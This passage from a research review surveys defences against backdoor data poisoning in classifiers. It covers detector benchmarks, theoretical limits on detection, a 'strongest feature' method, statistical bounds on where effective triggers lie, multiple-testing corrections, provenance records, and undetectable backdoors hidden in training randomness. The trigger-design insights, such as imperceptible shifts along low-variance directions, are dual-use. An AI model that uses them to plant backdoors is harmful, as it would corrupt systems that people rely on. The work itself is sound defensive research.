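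Spectral signatures did badly on CIFAR-100. Averaged over attacks and architectures, the attack success rate after the defence was 41.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 63.5% at 1%, 79.6% at 5% and 95.3% at 20%. The size of the classes helps explain this, since CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images but only 500 per class. If 1% of the training images are poisoned and moved to one target label, that label has about as many poisoned images as clean ones. At 20%, the 10,000 poisoned images outnumber the clean ones by about 20 to 1. The poisoned images are then no longer the outliers, and the defender may remove clean images instead.

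No defence did well in every setting. Metasift, which works on the data before training, was the only one to succeed on ImageNet, where it cut attack success to 1% or less and kept accuracy between 66% and 80%, but on CIFAR-100 it reduced average accuracy to about 12%. In a separate test, Neural Cleanse and two other detectors generally recognised models with successful BadNets backdoors but missed those with a successful clean-label backdoor called Narcissus. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that tuning might have improved the results. None of their five attacks used a natural trigger, such as contrast or an everyday object, so the evaluation doesn't show how these defences handle such triggers.

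Teams in a contest described in *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) had to tell backdoored image classifiers from clean ones without knowing the attack, using one minute of computing time per model. The winners were right 79% of the time and the tenth-placed team 65%. Even 79% accuracy would be too low for screening downloaded models if backdoors are rare. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, a detector that correctly classified 79% of both kinds would flag 79 of the 100 backdoored models in a set of 10,000, along with 2,079 clean ones. Fewer than 4% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

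The choice of test models also affects such scores. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) uses 216 backdoored models and 72 clean ones, so a detector that flagged every model would be right 75% of the time. The paper also includes only backdoored models whose detection score was above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 on triggered ones. This excludes failed attacks, but also backdoors that work only some of the time, as a weak statistical bias might.

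### Why data alone cannot identify an attacker

Better engineering might fix some of these failures, but Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no detector can work without assumptions. They illustrate this with an example in which poisoning the data by pasting hats onto correctly labelled pictures of cats made a hat work as a trigger for "cat".

Now suppose that a photographer who likes cats in hats had contributed the same pictures. The files and labels would be identical to those in the attack. A detector that receives only the dataset must give the same result in both cases, so it either misses the attack or flags the photographer's harmless pictures. More computing power would not help, because the two cases differ in how the pictures came to exist, which the dataset does not record.

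Some backdoors can still be detected. A yellow square on hundreds of road signs is suspicious because people know what road signs usually look like. That knowledge is the kind of assumption about clean data that Khaddaj and colleagues say a detector needs. They support their argument with examples rather than a formal proof, but the case of two identical datasets is hard to dispute.

Some defences don't assume that poisoned examples are separable or that the trigger is small. Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL) instead assumes that training on poisoned examples does not help the network classify clean ones. A clean-label attack can break this assumption because its poisoned images are correctly labelled. Other defences guarantee protection against any attack below a certain size. The guarantee requires every useful natural feature to occur in more examples than the attacker can change, but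 real datasets contain many useful features that are rare.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training examples have that feature. A higher output means more confidence in the example's label. The strength is the gain from one more example:

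$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

One more picture of a rare dog breed may help the network a lot with that breed, while one more picture with some sky in it changes very little. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of examples.

The detector first estimates how much including each example in training raises a network's output on every other example. Each experiment based these estimates on 100,000 small networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. Including one poisoned example should raise the output on the others, since the network learns the same rule from all of them. The detector therefore searches for a group of examples with unusually strong mutual effects. An exact search would take too long, so the detector runs many approximate searches, scores each example by how often it appears in the groups they find,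 and removes the 10% with the highest scores.

The table gives the percentage accuracy on images containing the trigger for five of the team's eight experiments. A successful defence should bring this close to the network's clean accuracy of about 87%.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1.5% | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
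| Wrong labels | 5% | 12.9 | 12.9 | 13.6 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| Clean-label | 1.5% | 75.6 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| Clean-label | 5% | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Clean-label, no perturbation | 10% | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

The strongest-feature detector never fell below 83% in the eight experiments, whereas each of the others had at least one much lower result. ISPL did slightly better in six of the eight experiments and always kept more clean accuracy, which the strongest-feature detector lowered by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The strongest-feature detector's advantage is therefore consistency. Spectral signatures did poorly against wrong-label attacks, which is surprising given Tran and colleagues' success with the method on the same dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and used a different network, which may explain some of the difference.

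One experiment exposed a weakness in the assumption. With wrong labels on 5% of the data, the detector's measure of strength was at first little better than chance at ranking poisoned examples above clean ones. Half of the dataset already contained enough poisoned examples for a model to learn the rule fully, so adding one more made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. Training on random 30% subsets fixed the problem. The researchers could tell that the first setting had failed because they knew which examples were poisoned. A defender would not know this and would have to try several subset sizes.

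Khaddaj and colleagues reason that a successful trigger must be strong at some number of poisoned examples, because the network goes from not responding to the trigger to responding to it as that number rises. This is true, but the detector measures strength at only one number. A variance trigger might escape detection for the same reason as the 5% attack, since INK succeeded about equally often with 250 and 500 relabelled pictures.

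A natural feature could also be stronger than the trigger. This is most likely for small, distinctive groups that the network can't classify without an example, such as a rare breed or a set of near-identical photographs from one camera. A planted trigger is weaker if only some of the pictures containing it have the target label, or if those pictures are easy to classify without it. The detector might then delete the rare breed and leave the backdoor in place.

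Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would be the more effective trigger, so there would be no reason for a defence to prioritise the planted one. This makes sense if the aim is to remove whatever an attacker could exploit most easily. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the data, and deleting a useful feature makes the model worse. The detector removes the 10% of examples it ranks highest even when the dataset is clean, so removal isn't evidence of an attack.

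### Where an effective trigger lies

Statistical theory offers some help by showing what a trigger needs in order to work. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2024, consider an attacker who shifts a share $\rho$ of the training inputs by the same vector $\eta$ and gives them all the target label. Let $r_{\text{clean}}$ and $r_{\text{trig}}$ be the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs, and $r_{\text{mix}}$ its error on data with the same mixture as the training set. If the shift is large enough, the errors have these upper limits:

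$$r_{\text{clean}} \leq \frac{r_{\text{mix}}}{1-\rho} + C\left(\frac{H}{1-\rho}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad r_{\text{trig}} \leq \frac{r_{\text{mix}}}{\rho} + C\left(\frac{H}{\rho}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$H$ measures how often clean inputs are at least a quarter of the trigger's length away from their class average, measured along the trigger's direction. $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on how the error is measured. More training data normally reduces $r_{\text{mix}}$, but it does not change $H$.

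If $\rho = 1\%$, $H = 0.0001$, and $C$ and $\alpha$ are both 1, the second term is about 0.0001 for clean inputs and about 0.01 for triggered ones. A low poisoning rate therefore protects clean accuracy but gives a much weaker guarantee that the trigger will work.

The lower limits show when an attack must fail:

$$r_{\text{clean}} \geq C_1(\rho G)^{\beta} - C_2\, r_{\text{mix}}^{\alpha/\beta}, \qquad r_{\text{trig}} \geq C_1\big((1-\rho)G\big)^{\beta} - C_2\, r_{\text{mix}}^{\alpha/\beta}$$

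Here $C_1$, $C_2$ and $\beta$ are constants, and $G$ is the lowest density of clean inputs from the non-target class in a small region one trigger's length from that class's average. If $G$ is large, clean and triggered inputs occupy the same region. The model can't give identical inputs two different labels, so some error remains however much data it has.

An effective trigger thus moves inputs to where clean inputs are rare. For normally distributed data, the best direction is the one in which clean inputs vary least. The size of the trigger must also grow with the size of the dataset $n$, but only in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$. If clean inputs don't vary at all in some direction, a shift of any size can work. For example, if one corner pixel is black in every clean image, making it slightly lighter perfectly separates triggered images from clean ones, even though a person can't see the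 change. This helps explain why triggers that people can't see sometimes succeed.

Experiments support this. In a simulation with two clusters of points, triggered inputs had the lowest error when the shift was in the direction in which the points varied least, at right angles to the line between the clusters. On CIFAR-10, increasing the pixel value of a patch from 15 to 30 (out of 255) raised the attack success rate from 87% to 99%.

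A defender can look for the same separation, but it isn't always in the direction of greatest variance. Suppose clean inputs have a variance of 3 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and an attacker shifts 1% of them by one unit in the second direction. This adds 0.0099 to the smaller variance, almost doubling it, but that variance is still far below 3. A search for the direction of greatest variance would miss the change, but a comparison with the variances in clean data would show it clearly.

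The theory assumes that every input shifts by the same amount, so it applies less directly to the triggers in this reference. Raising the contrast, for example, shifts each image differently. A natural trigger also overlaps with clean data by definition, so a contrast backdoor should reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary high-contrast pictures. Wang, Kundu and colleagues leave open what happens as the poisoning rate approaches zero. This case matters because Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of documents can poison a corpus even as it grows.

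### Testing thousands of features

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still test every feature that a program can list, such as words, objects, colours and image statistics, for a link to the label. As in the search for patterns in ImageNet, some of the links found by testing many features will be coincidences. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 features with no connection to the label, and the defender flags any feature whose link is strong enough that it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The defender will still flag about 500 of them.

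The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{10{,}000} = 0.000005$$

This raises the threshold for a test that counts skews in either direction from a z-score of about 2 to about 4.6. The chance of even one false alarm among the 10,000 features is then at most 5%, whether or not the features are correlated. A threshold of 3, like DeBITE's, would flag about 27 meaningless features.

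Longer lists need only slightly higher thresholds. Testing all 50 million pairs of the 10,000 features would raise the threshold to about 6.1. The planted word in the earlier example, with a z-score of 5.4, would pass the original threshold but not this one, while the relabelled high-contrast pictures, with a z-score of 67, would pass both. Testing many statistics is therefore a practical defence, as long as one of them is close to the attacker's.

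Rare features need a test that uses exact probabilities, because the z-score exaggerates their significance. If 10% of examples have the target label, a word that occurs three times, always with that label, has a z-score of 5.2. But the probability of this happening by chance is $0.1^3$, or one in 1,000, so among 10,000 words that each occur three times, about ten would appear only with the target label.

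The correction removes chance findings but keeps real correlations, including innocent ones. "Brilliant", with a z-score of 8 in the earlier example, still exceeds the threshold because it occurs more often in positive reviews. Large datasets make this worse because even a tiny skew can reach a high z-score. If half of all reviews are positive, a word that appears in about 13,000 reviews, 52% of them positive, has a z-score of 4.6. That skew is real, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

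### Reference data, provenance and experiments

A defender can use a trusted reference dataset to check which correlations existed before the attack. In BITE's poisoned film reviews, "also" and "perhaps" both had a z-score of 10.5. Suppose the defender has a clean collection with the original counts. "Also" is 88% positive in the poisoned data and 71% in the clean collection, and a standard test of the difference gives a z-score of about 3.5. "Perhaps" is 95% positive in the poisoned data and 36% in the clean collection, which gives about 6.7. "Perhaps" now stands out more because the attack created its positive bias, whereas "also" was already mostly positive. "Brilliant" would no longer stand out if it had the same bias in both collections.

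Trusted data also help with general detectors. Chen and colleagues recommend using trusted data to find the normal silhouette score, since the right threshold varies between datasets. But they note that some earlier defences needed between 10,000 and 60,000 trusted MNIST images, which is almost enough to train a clean network instead. A reference dataset from the same supplier may also contain the same planted correlation. If the reference data are older or come from a different camera, harmless differences may look like an attack.

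Provenance records show who supplied or labelled each example. This information was missing from the cats-in-hats case, where the pictures were the same but their origins differed. If nearly all the high-contrast pictures incorrectly labelled "airplane" came from one contractor, the defender knows whose work to check. An honest contractor might also produce an unusual pattern, for instance by specialising in airport photographs. Assigning pictures to labellers at random removes this explanation, because each labeller should then receive a similar mixture. Giving some pictures to two labellers would reveal disagreements directly.

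Records are less useful if an attacker can forge them or contribute under many names, and they are difficult to use automatically. Chen and colleagues describe a 2017 defence that judges data by its effect on the model's performance. Baracaldo and colleagues, who proposed it, call it a data provenance approach in their paper's title. It requires a lot of retraining, and it fails against backdoors because the defender's test set contains no triggered inputs, so removing the poisoned data doesn't change the measured performance.

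A defender can test whether the model uses a correlation by changing one feature of the inputs, leaving the rest as it was, and comparing the predictions. If raising the contrast of 1,000 clean pictures increases the share classified as airplanes from 10% to 95%, the model clearly responds to contrast. A smaller increase could come from damage to the pictures, so the defender should also run the original and altered pictures through a trusted model. Testing 50 kinds of alteration against ten labels requires 500 comparisons, for which the Bonferroni threshold is a z-score of about 3.9.

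Such an experiment shows how dangerous a feature is but not where it came from. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture also changes the predictions of an unpoisoned ImageNet model. The defender also has to choose the right alteration, and for some backdoors this may be impossible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, yet misclassifies inputs altered with a secret key. Unlike the hat argument, this result concerns an attacker who controls the training. Checking that the trainer followed the agreed procedure is not enough, because the attacker can hide the backdoor in the random numbers that training uses. A complete record of a model's origins would therefore have to include where its randomness came from, as Shumailov and colleagues recommend for the order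 of the data.
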